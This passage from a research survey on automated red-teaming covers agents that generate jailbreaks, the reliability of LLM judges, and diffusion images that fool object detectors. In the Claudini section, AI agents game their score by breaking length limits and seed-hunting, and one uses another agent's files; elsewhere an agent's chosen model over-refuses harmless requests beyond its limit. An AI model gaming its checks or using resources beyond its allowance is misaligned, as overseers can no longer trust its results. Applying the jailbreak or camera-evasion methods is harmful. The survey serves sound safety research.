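where r is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models count as successful. The other terms reward variety: d measures how much the prompts differ from each other, n is the share that differ from those of the last three cycles, c is the share of harm categories with at least three successes, and t is the share of targets broken at least once. An agent that found one good trick and repeated it would therefore lose up to two-fifths of the score.

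Gautam and colleagues restricted the agent in two further runs against GPT-4.1 to test whether writing code helps. When the agent could adjust only numerical settings, it averaged 46% success over the last 13 of 30 cycles. When it could also add new written techniques, it averaged 64%, and when it could change the whole program, 79%. The best single cycles of the two less restricted runs were similar, at 83% and 85%. Being able to restructure the program seems to have helped mainly by keeping success high, since each newly added technique soon produced prompts like the old ones.

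For the main result, the researchers selected 200 successful prompts from a run against four other models. They sent these to five models that the agent had never attacked, and compared them with existing sets of test prompts. The strongest existing set was JBDistill-Bench, which was itself selected from earlier attacks.

| Model not used in development | AutoRISE | JBDistill-Bench | Difference in points |
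|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% | +51.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% | +23.4 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% | +1.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% | −1.6 |
| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% | +17.0 |

GPT-4.1-mini contributes most to the average gain of 17 points. It is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which was one of the four models the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the average gain is 8.5 points. The comparison is also between fixed lists of prompts, so it does not show how AutoRISE would compare with a live attacker such as PAIR.

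A second run targeted two better-defended OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The nine starting techniques worked only 1–2% of the time, but after a long search the agent built two new components that produced 97% of its successes. The resulting prompts worked on 12.2% of tries against GPT-5.4 and 26.8% against o4-mini, up to 16 points better than the older sets. Against GPT-5.2, which the agent had not practised on, the rate was 8.5%. A prompt that had broken GPT-5.4 once did so again only about 29% of the time.

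The two runs together took about 15.4 hours and cost $116, more than half of which was spent on the judges. Each successful jailbreak cost about 7 cents in the first run and 29 cents in the second.

*Claudini* (2026), from researchers in Tübingen, London and the MATS training programme, applies the same idea to a more technical kind of attack. Its agents improve on GCG, which searches for character strings. They start with more than 30 published variants and their scores, then repeatedly write a new search algorithm and test it with a fixed amount of computation. The agent in the main experiments was again Claude Code.

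One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight guard classifier from OpenAI. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best published algorithm got 47.5% past the guard, while the best algorithms from two separate agent runs got 75% and 80% past it. The other main target was a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had hardened against prompt injection. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded against it on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older algorithm, even though the agents had developed theirs on unrelated models and a meaningless practice task. The second comparison is more convincing because the researchers had first used an automatic tuner to improve the older algorithms too.

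The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published algorithms and tuning the settings. Their few new ideas mostly concerned how to restart a search that had got stuck. When the researchers gave the agents only the original GCG and internet access, the results were far worse. Like GCG, the new algorithms cannot search directly against a hosted model.

The agents also gamed the score. Late in one run, after Claude had stopped finding real improvements, it exceeded the permitted length of the attack string and searched for random seeds that happened to score well. Its practice score improved sharply, but its results on unseen requests did not. A different agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found another agent's work on the shared computers and began to build on it, so the researchers stopped the run and returned it to an earlier point. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming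 AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had a related problem when they asked an agent to make a small model safer. They allowed the rate of unnecessary refusals to rise by at most five percentage points over the starting model. The version the agent selected exceeded that limit on the final test, refusing harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments (7.2%), while the starting model had refused none. Agents that can check their score repeatedly should therefore also be evaluated on a test they cannot see.

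Anthropic has built an agent of this general type for its own safeguards. It published Anvil, a system based on Claude that searches for jailbreaks without human direction, on 13 November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives results in three areas:

- In biology, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 test combinations, and equalled them in the other.
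- In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.
- In a test of whether a model would leak its private reasoning, it found the first substantial leak after 435 requests. Human experts had needed about 102,200.

For comparison, human testers in one bounty programme for Anthropic's biology classifiers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. In October, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) had reported that an automated Anthropic system got the same score and found the weaknesses within 48 hours.

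These large differences measure different things. The biology result measures severity, not the success rate per attempt. The ratio of 235 to 1 in requests compares one first discovery with another, where luck matters a great deal. The human experts presumably used scripts too, since 102,200 requests are too many to type by hand.

### What training adds to prompting

GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so comparing the two is a clear way to measure the effect of training. OpenAI gave both models the same tools and the same ten tasks, each of which was to make a coding agent leak data. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red also succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and it tended to make more queries.

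Training an assistant to attack may make it less reluctant as well as more skilled, which could explain some of the difference. That explanation is unlikely here because the results on the easy tasks were even, and reluctance would have affected those too.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, provides independent evidence on a much smaller scale. It describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with about 36,000 attack-writing prompts. The trained model was more successful than the untrained model given the same kind of detailed prompts. The improvement extended to goals absent from training, such as types of harmful behaviour that ordinary content filters seldom cover. The researchers measured success on those goals with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. These detectors had played no part in the training reward, so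 the model could not have learned to tailor its output to them. It may have learned some simpler things, though, such as to format its output well, which the reward also favoured, and to disregard its earlier safety training.

Training thus appears to help most where prompting is no longer enough, on hard targets and when many queries are available. But GPT-5.5 improved when it had the query tool, so access to the target matters a great deal even without training. AutoRISE's agent also substantially raised success against GPT-4.1 without changing any model's parameters. No published test compares a trained attacker with a method-writing agent on the same tasks, so it is unclear which approach achieves more for the same amount of money.

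The evidence for GPT-Red and Anvil also comes mainly from the companies that built them. OpenAI chose the scenarios, ran the copy of the competition and graded the results, and it benefits from reporting both a strong attacker and a new model that withstands it. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, so outsiders cannot repeat the work and can test the released models only with the attackers available to them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* tested two Anthropic models with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the target's replies. These results are useful for judging Anthropic's models, but they cannot confirm what a trained attacker or Anvil would find.

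*Claudini* is easier to check, because its code and attacks are public and anyone can download the targets it used. It argues that a new defence should at least survive an agent that searches for attacks against it specifically. The equivalent for GPT-5.6 would be an attacker trained against that model, preferably by someone other than OpenAI.

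## Language models as judges of whether an attack worked

Most attacks on a chatbot end in a reply, and someone has to judge whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Few produce a result that a program can check, like the changed price on the vending machine in OpenAI's office. People are the best judges, but they are slow and expensive, and attacks such as PAIR and TAP need a verdict after every message. Researchers therefore use software for most of this judging.

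*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found no agreed method for judging whether an attack worked. Some papers used human labels, others searched replies for stock refusal phrases or ran a trained classifier, and many asked a chat model such as GPT-4.

Searching a response for stock refusal phrases takes almost no compute, but it can mistake refusals for successful attacks and successful attacks for refusals. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of the first error, in which the goal is an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model replies with a warning to keep detergent away from children, and the search counts this as a successful attack because it contains no stock refusal. The second error can occur when a model supplies the forbidden content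 but adds that it is illegal, because some phrase lists treat "illegal" as a sign of refusal.

### What the judge reads

A language-model judge normally receives the goal, the target's reply and a rubric (a set of written scoring rules). It needs the goal because a reply can look harmless on its own. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) gives the example of a model answering that a few hours is fine, which is harmful if the question was whether a parent can leave a one-year-old at home alone.

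The researchers used GPT-4 as the judge and based its rubric on the rules of the company whose model was being tested. For an OpenAI model, the instructions included OpenAI's usage policy, the request, the reply and a five-point scale, on which a refusal scored 1 and a reply that fully carried out the prohibited request scored 5. For a Meta model, the researchers used Meta's policy instead. GPT-4 had to write out its reasoning before giving a score, and only a 5 counted towards the reported rate of harmful replies. Moderation tools of the time looked mainly for toxic or explicit language and missed most of the replies that GPT-4 judged harmful. On a model that the researchers had deliberately retrained on harmful examples, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10% of replies, while GPT-4 gave 92% the top score.

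A policy rubric takes its definition of harm from a provider's published policy, so the definition varies by provider. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) avoided this when they built *HarmBench*, a widely used set of test goals. They had GPT-4 condense the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection into one summary, which guided them as they wrote the goals by hand.

Rubrics also define success differently. Under HarmBench's rules, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to write a forbidden program, even if the code would not run, because the designers wanted to measure safety separately from skill. StrongREJECT, another common rubric, rates how specific and convincing a reply is (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). A vague, useless answer can therefore be a success under HarmBench and a failure under StrongREJECT, even when both judges apply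 their rubrics correctly.

### How to measure a judge

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people who have labelled the same replies. If "the attack worked" is the positive verdict, three measures matter most:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
- false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

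Precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that are real. The false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, and recall is the share of real successes that it identifies. Agreement, or accuracy, is the share of all replies on which the judge and the human raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

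Qi and colleagues compared their judge's ratings of 400 exchanges with those of four of the paper's authors. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when the scale was reduced to harmful or not harmful. The comparison was not fully independent, because GPT-4's written reasoning had helped the human raters settle three of their seven sharpest disagreements in a practice round.

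A judge can agree with people on most replies and have a low false positive rate, yet still be wrong about most of the successes it reports. If 20 of 1,000 replies are real successes, a judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% finds 18 of them and adds 49 false ones. It agrees with people on 95% of the replies, but its precision is only 27%, and it reports a success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. The problem is worst for well-defended models because real successes are rare, and the published success rates for these models are often in single digits.

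Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with one human rater on 82% of 288 replies and with the other on 81%, while the two raters agreed with each other on only 76%.

### Choosing a judge in 2023 and 2024

Chao and colleagues compared six judges before choosing one for PAIR. Three experts labelled 100 exchanges, about half of them real jailbreaks, and agreed with each other 95% of the time.

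| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | Real jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition (TDC) | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Phrase search (from GCG) | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Small BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

GPT-4's verdicts matched people's most often, but the researchers chose Llama Guard. They considered a false success worse than a missed one, and they wanted a judge with open weights so that others could repeat the work. They describe Llama Guard's false positive rate as the lowest of the six judges, although in their own figures BERT's is lower and GPT-4 Turbo's is the same. The choice is still defensible, since BERT missed three-quarters of the jailbreaks and GPT-4 Turbo is a closed model. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against closed judges,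 because a provider can change or withdraw one without notice. Such a change could matter a lot, since GPT-4 missed 7% of the jailbreaks and the newer GPT-4 Turbo missed 51%.

Llama Guard was less cautious about flagging replies in *MultiBreak* (2026). Human checks of the verdicts on the paper's multi-turn conversations showed that Llama Guard had flagged many harmless replies and that a GPT judge had a much lower false positive rate.

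A small specialised model can be a more accurate judge than GPT-4. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack*, trained DeBERTa, a compact text classifier, on 8,700 labelled pairs of requests and replies. On 200 test pairs, it was right 98% of the time with a false positive rate of 2%, compared with 69.5% and 35.4% for GPT-4. The test pairs came from the same collection as some of the training pairs, which gave the classifier an advantage.

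Ran and colleagues found no such clear winner on two other human-labelled datasets. GPT-4 with Qi and colleagues' policy rubric was right 79% of the time on the first and 90% on the second, while Beaver, an open-weight classifier, was right 89% and 82% of the time. A vote among five judges was no more accurate than the better of these two on either dataset.

Xiao and colleagues also found that using a weak judge to guide an attack inflated the measured success rate and led the search to a worse attack. They ran their search against GPT-3.5 with the small classifier from GPTFuzzer as the judge, and the best template appeared to work on 91% of goals. When they scored it with their own classifier, the figure was 23%. When they used their own classifier to guide the search from the start, the best template worked on 67%.

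### The audits of 2026

Researchers usually validate a judge on one collection of replies and then use it on others. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that three kinds of shift make this unreliable. Attack shift occurs when an attack distorts the target's replies until they no longer resemble those used for validation. Model shift occurs when the target's style is unfamiliar to the judge. Data shift occurs when the subject changes. For example, subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

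The audit used 100 HarmBench goals and four open-weight targets with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. It excluded closed models, partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for judging. The attacks were plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. A trained StrongREJECT judge screened all the replies, and people labelled only those it had flagged, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

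The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, a total of 6,642. The paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place, apparently by mistake. It also swaps two percentages, reporting 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The paper says that labels became rarer at each step from 1 to 5, so the harmful levels, 3 to 5, could not have made up 78%. With the percentages corrected, nearly four in five of the replies flagged by the screening judge were harmless.

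The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of 2,746 replies, on which guessing would score 50%. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the largest Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a positive verdict would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a judge called JailJudge gave a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Agreement between judges did not guarantee accuracy either, since for some goals they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

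The near-chance accuracy applies only to the hard cases, because the screening had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. On an unscreened set in another audit, the same HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. But a success rate counts only flagged replies, so errors among them distort it more than the overall accuracy suggests. In the paper's main illustration, Best-of-N has the highest reported success rate of the attacks and the lowest after correction for false positives.

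*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), the audit with the unscreened set, compared the HarmBench classifier with three small chat models prompted to act as judges. It used 596 replies from HarmBench's validation data, each labelled by three people. The last column below, derived from Gao's figures, gives the success rate implied by each judge's verdicts on those replies.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
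|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Gao then took the replies that each judge had correctly marked as harmful, left the harmful text intact and added harmless text around it. At least one of four such framings reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. A single refusal sentence at the start was enough in 39% to 88% of cases. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases, and after Gao resolved their five disagreements, all 80 still counted as harmful. In two of the five, the refusal sentence had misled one of the human checkers. The classifier was instead vulnerable to a GCG-style search, which needs access to the judge's weights and reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts.

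These reversals hide successful attacks, so a target that apologises first and then complies could look safer than it is. The evidence applies mainly to simple judges. Gao's chat models had at most about 7 billion parameters and used untuned instructions, and the 100% figure rests on only 16 replies.

Davis and colleagues gave different judge models the same instructions and got very different results. I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, had a success rate of 6% with a Qwen model as judge and 88% with a Gemma model. They reran each attack with each judge, so some of the difference may come from the attacks themselves.

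Mu's results are much more favourable. Mu tested six judging methods on two human-labelled sets, using the same 27-billion-parameter model for the five methods that needed a chat model. The best method, JADES, splits the goal into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It was right 92% and 95% of the time on the two sets, with false positive rates of 6% and 4%. StrongREJECT's rubric was right 90% and 93% of the time. The second set contained no easy refusals that could have raised the scores.

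That set also shows that accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. A simpler judge, from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, was right on 85.5% of the 330 replies, but its precision was only 65%. Only 73 of the replies were real successes, so a judge that never reported a success would have been right 78% of the time.

Part of the difference between these studies seems to come from which model applies the rubric. When Davis and colleagues had models with 8 to 12 billion parameters apply StrongREJECT's rubric, the models gave plain refusals an average score of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the correct score was 0. A rubric that works well with one model therefore needs to be checked again with another.

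### Correcting a reported rate

Both Schwinn and colleagues and Gao recommend a simple correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

If a paper reports a 60% attack success rate and half of the judge's positive verdicts are wrong, the corrected rate is 30%. The reported rate counts both true and false positives, and multiplying it by the judge's precision keeps only the true ones.

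The precision correction does not add back the successes that the judge missed. Dividing the result by recall does, so if the judge's recall is 0.75, the 30% becomes 40%. In Gao's data, the precision correction lowers the HarmBench classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. It leaves Qwen2.5-7B's 8% almost unchanged, because that judge's problem is low recall. Precision also depends on how many attacks succeed, so a precision figure measured on one attack and target may be badly wrong for another.

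Repeated tries make false positives more serious. If an attack stops at the first positive verdict, the retry formula also applies to false successes, with the false positive rate in place of p. At a 2% false positive rate, a hundred independent tries at an impossible goal have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. Over Best-of-N's 10,000 tries, even a rate of one in 10,000 would give a 63% chance.

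Real verdicts are not independent, and PAIR's results show that the formula can greatly overestimate false successes. PAIR sent 90 messages to Claude 2.1 for each of 100 goals, and Llama Guard counted none of the 9,000 replies as a success. At the 7% false positive rate measured earlier, it would have flagged about 630. Its false positives evidently come from borderline replies rather than flat refusals. An attack that gets many evasive, half-compliant answers will therefore collect more false successes than one that gets firm refusals.

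### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of the experiment's replies. Gao asks authors to report the judge's precision and recall on such a sample, give the corrected success rate beside the raw one, and test whether harmless framing changes the verdicts. Gao also advises them to prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted chat model.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) follows part of this advice. Two doctoral students labelled 300 conversations, and the researchers used the labels to estimate that the judge had a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%. They put the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. With those rates, however, the error stays that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%, and a true rate of 10% would be measured as 19%.

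Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each goal before declaring success. If the judge's precision is 0.5 and its errors are independent, one flagged reply has a 50% chance of being a real success, and five have a 97% chance of including at least one. Collecting more replies helps less when the judge keeps making the same mistake on a goal. They also offer ReliableBench, which contains the 41 goals on which judges were most accurate. Average accuracy was 70% on these goals and either 57% or 53% on all 100, as the paper gives both figures. However, a benchmark restricted to goals that are easy to judge may leave out subtle harms.

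Davis and colleagues instead have a model read only the reply and write the request that the reply would satisfy. In a second call, a model writes five decoy requests, which resemble the original goal but ask for something different. In further calls, a model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original goal, or neither. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. Given the detergent warning, a model would reconstruct a request for safety advice, which does not match the original goal of an advertisement for eating detergent.

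This method narrowed the range of results for I-GCG from 82 points to 12. It is conservative by design, and on one test set about 40% of the replies that fulfilled a harmful request contained too little information for the model to reconstruct the request. The researchers warn against using the method alone to certify a model as safe.

Researchers can also combine a judge with human review. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), GPT-4o screened the replies to automated attacks, and people reviewed the 464 it had marked as harmful. They also checked 100 of the replies it had passed and found no successful attacks among them. GPT-4o missed more of the multi-turn jailbreaks by people, so the researchers put human review first for those.

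Judging is easier when a successful attack leaves a record. *SynChain* (2026) describes attacks on AI agents that use computers, where the judge can read a log of what the agent did. In a blind check of 100 runs, the judge agreed with people on 96, and all four errors were false positives.

### Comparisons that survive a faulty judge

A judge can get the level of success wrong and still put two attacks in the right order. If π is the true share of successful replies and f is the false positive rate, the judge reports

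R = f + (recall − f) × π.

If a judge has the same recall and the same false positive rate f for two attacks, the measured gap between their success rates per reply is the true gap multiplied by (recall − f). The attacks stay in the same order as long as recall exceeds f. For Llama Guard in PAIR's test, the multiplier is 0.53 − 0.07 = 0.46, so a true gap of 20 percentage points would appear as about 9.

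Davis and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With the reconstruction method, all three judge models ranked four attacks in the same order. PAIR came first, followed by SlotGCG (another GCG variant), I-GCG and PAP, which rewrites a request once using persuasion. PAIR's score varied from 64% to 86% depending on the judge model. When the models gave plain yes-or-no verdicts, the order was less stable. Gemma ranked I-GCG first, while the other two ranked PAIR first.

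A judge's error rates are most plausibly equal for two attacks when both have the same target, goals and number of tries, and neither has been tuned to the judge. Best-of-N uses a different number of tries, and it fell from first to last in the ranking after correction. The version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores is tuned to the judge, so it may learn to produce responses that the judge mislabels. Correction can also change the size of a lead without changing the order, as when hand labelling cut TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo by more than half.

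Comparisons between targets are less reliable, because a judge may score one model's style of response more accurately than another's. This cannot explain a gap as large as the one between PAIR's 88% success rate on Vicuna and 0% on Claude 2.1, which were scored by the same judge. But the judge could entirely account for a gap of a few points between two models, and a difference in judges could entirely account for a much larger gap between two papers.

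## Image generators used to mislead vision systems and multimodal assistants

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A tester can therefore judge an attack without a language model, for example by checking whether the detector has labelled something else as a stop sign. People still have to look at the picture, because the attack counts only if they don't see a stop sign in it.

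Multimodal assistants, which are chat models that accept pictures as well as text, again raise the problem of judging replies. They also usually have to understand the generated picture, because it carries part of a forbidden request, whereas a picture made for a detector has to cause a misreading.

### What detectors use and people do not

People recognise a stop sign by its shape, colour, wording and surface pattern. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, call these robust features. A non-robust feature is a regularity in the pixels that helps a neural network predict the right label but means nothing to a person. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network can come to depend on both kinds of feature.

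An image generator may learn both the features people rely on to recognise an object and the features a detector relies on. If it does, a user can ask for a stop sign without the first kind, and the image may still contain the second. Sato and colleagues named this the Natural Denoising Diffusion attack. It needs only a written description, whereas earlier attacks repeatedly adjusted an image against a detector.

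The researchers used three diffusion models to generate pictures of stop signs, fire hydrants and horses, altering the robust features separately and in combination. They then ran five common detectors on the pictures. The table gives the average share of stop-sign pictures that the detectors labelled as stop signs.

| Image generator | Ordinary stop sign | All four robust features altered |
|---|---|---|
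| DALL-E 2 | 95% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 74% | 28% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 98% | 32% |

The paper's best-known result comes from a milder change, in which DeepFloyd IF altered only the sign's wording. Detectors still found a stop sign in 88% of the pictures, while 93% of human answers said there was none. However, the 82 participants found a stop sign in only 65% of real photographs of one and 56% of ordinary generated ones, so the new wording lowered recognition from 56% to 7%. A sign with different wording can also remain red and octagonal, so participants may have been rejecting the word rather than the object.

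Sato and colleagues ran two experiments to find the cause. In the first, they trained one classifier on normal photographs and another on photographs processed to remove non-robust features. Both recognised 93% of the ordinary generated stop signs. When all four robust features were altered, the normal classifier recognised 78% and the other 61%. Non-robust features therefore seem to explain part of the effect, but perhaps not all of it, since the second classifier still recognised most of the altered signs. Either the processing left some non-robust features in place or the image generators did not fully remove the robust ones. The researchers did not have people check every picture, and they say their evidence does not settle the cause.

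The second experiment tested whether the generator and the detector simply share quirks learned from the same training photographs. Small generators and classifiers trained on different halves of a dataset worked together almost as well as those trained on the same half. This is evidence against that explanation, although the experiment used tiny pictures and much simpler models.

The researchers also printed 11 of the pictures and showed them to the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. Eight (73%) appeared on the driver's display as stop signs. The researchers had chosen the 11 for their high scores on other detectors, so this is not the rate for a typical generated picture. The effect was also less reliable when the distance varied, and they concluded that it might not pose an immediate threat to fast-moving cars. They told Tesla before publishing.

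### Natural-looking patches that hide people

Stable Diffusion can also help stop a detector from finding something that is there. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) made patches, or wearable printed pictures, designed to lower a detector's confidence that a person is present. They present the work as protection from unwanted surveillance, but someone with worse motives could use the same patches to evade a security camera.

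Older patches worked well but looked like bursts of coloured noise. Lin and colleagues start from an ordinary generated picture, such as a dog, and search for a variant that hides the wearer from a person detector. At each step, a program simulates the patch on photographs of pedestrians and measures the detector's confidence. It then works backwards through the detector and the diffusion model to find a change that would lower that confidence. The written description guides the diffusion model throughout, which keeps the picture looking like a dog. Without the description, the patches became as unnatural as the older ones before they worked equally well.

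The researchers scored detectors by mean average precision, a measure that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They set each detector's score without a patch at 100%, so a lower score means a more effective patch. The middle column shows the average score across nine detectors, and the last shows the share of votes in which a panel of 114 people called the patches natural.

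| Patch | Detector score | Votes for "natural" |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 73% | – |
| Stable Diffusion picture without the search | 66% | – |
| Stable Diffusion patch, optimised against all nine detectors | 32% | 69% |
| Patch from an older kind of image generator | 37% | 14% |
| Older patch with no attempt at naturalness | 20% | 3% |

The generated picture alone scored only seven points below random noise. Most of the patch's effect came from the search against the detectors, while the image generator mainly made the result look natural. That natural look made the attack less effective, since the least natural patch was still the most effective. The evidence for an improvement over the older image generator is also weaker than it looks. Patches that Lin and colleagues optimised against a single detector averaged between 38% and 55%, all worse than the older generator's 37%, which also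 came from training on one detector.

Looking natural also helped the Stable Diffusion patch against a defence called SAC, which finds suspicious patches and masks them before the detector runs. SAC raised one detector's score from 3% to 25% against the noisy patch but left it at 12% against the Stable Diffusion patch. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because SAC's developers trained it on noise. In a filmed test with two people wearing printed T-shirts, detection scores fell to about 23% both indoors and outdoors. The wearers stayed about two metres from the camera, so the test does not show what happens at typical street-camera distances.

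### What a street scene does to the effect

Sato and colleagues' detector tests used the generated pictures by themselves. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) tested such pictures as part of a larger scene. They took pictures that Sato's team had released and inserted each one into a blank image and into a street photograph, at the same position and size. The detector generally mislabelled fewer of them in the street, and the size of the drop depended on which features the description had altered. Pictures from Midjourney showed the same pattern as those from Stable Diffusion. The choice of street also mattered, as one picture scored 0.80 for "stop sign" in one street, above the usual threshold of 0.5, and went undetected in another.

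MAGIC is the researchers' answer to this weakness. It divides the attack among three agents, each of them a multimodal language model with its own instructions:

1. A generation agent writes a description, and Stable Diffusion 2 turns it into a picture.
2. A deployment agent examines a photograph of the scene and chooses a position and size.
3. An examination agent runs the target detector on the combined image and obtains a naturalness score from a separate language model. If either result falls short, it revises the goal and the process starts again.

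This is the same feedback loop as in PAIR, with a detector's confidence score in place of a judge's rating. Xing and colleagues tested MAGIC digitally on six photographs from car-mounted cameras with three detectors. Its pictures fooled the detectors 79% to 91% of the time, depending on the scene. The best of the earlier pictures, placed at random, had success rates of 40% to 51%, and those with all four robust features altered had rates of 5% to 10%. When the researchers counted only detections with at least 0.8 confidence, MAGIC's rate in one scene fell from 81% to 59%.

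They also removed parts of the system in two of the scenes to find out which ones mattered.

| Version | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation agent alone | 3% | 1% |
| Generation and deployment agents | 5% | 5% |
| Generation agent with feedback from the detector | 45% | 50% |
| Full system | 81% | 84% |

Without feedback, a language model's descriptions almost never produced a picture that deceived the detector. Most of the improvement came from testing the picture on the detector and trying again. The comparison with the earlier pictures is therefore uneven, because those were fixed, while MAGIC could revise its pictures until the detector responded.

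MAGIC's naturalness score is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers whether the position and size look reasonable, but not whether a passer-by would see a stop sign, which is the other requirement for a valid attack.

The researchers also ran physical tests, in which they printed pictures and photographed them at a bus stop and beside a road near a college. All the printed pictures shown in the paper fooled YOLOv10, the newest of the three detectors, though generally with lower confidence than in the digital tests. The paper gives examples but no success rate for the physical tests, so they show that the attack can work outdoors but not how often.

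### Traffic signs on the road, and a defence that removed the real ones

The most extensive road tests are in Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, combines the two earlier ideas. Like Sato's attack it makes a detector see a sign that is not there, and like Lin's it uses the detector to steer the diffusion model. The search minimises

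L = Lₛ + λL_d,

where L_d is high when the detector is not confident that it sees the chosen sign, Lₛ is high when the picture departs from the intended design, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term is there to keep out features that would give the sign away to a person, such as the word "STOP".

Removing only the detector term cut success on stop signs from 82% to under 1%. Removing only the design term raised success to 89%, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP" and no longer counted as an attack.

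Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign with Sato's attack and with SIB, an older method that adjusts individual pixels. They inserted the pictures into 1,000 varied scenes and ran eight detectors on them. They also asked 121 people whether each picture showed a real stop sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

| Picture | Average success on eight detectors | People who saw a stop sign | People who found it likely in daily life |
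|---|---|---|---|
| Real stop sign | – | 90% | – |
| Natural Denoising Diffusion, without "STOP" | 15% | 26% | 18% |
| Natural Denoising Diffusion, with "STOP" | 46% | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 17% | 21% | 12% |
| DiffSign | 83% | 21% | 41% |

The 15% rate for Natural Denoising Diffusion is far below the 88% that Sato and colleagues reported for altered wording. The two teams used different descriptions and image generators, and Ma's team also shrank and rotated the pictures and put them in front of real backgrounds. MAGIC's comparison would lead us to expect a lower rate under those conditions.

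DiffSign's own results leave some doubt about how well the attack would escape notice. Although it was less conspicuous than the other attacks that people did not take for stop signs, a fifth of the participants saw a stop sign, and most thought the picture unlikely to appear in daily life.

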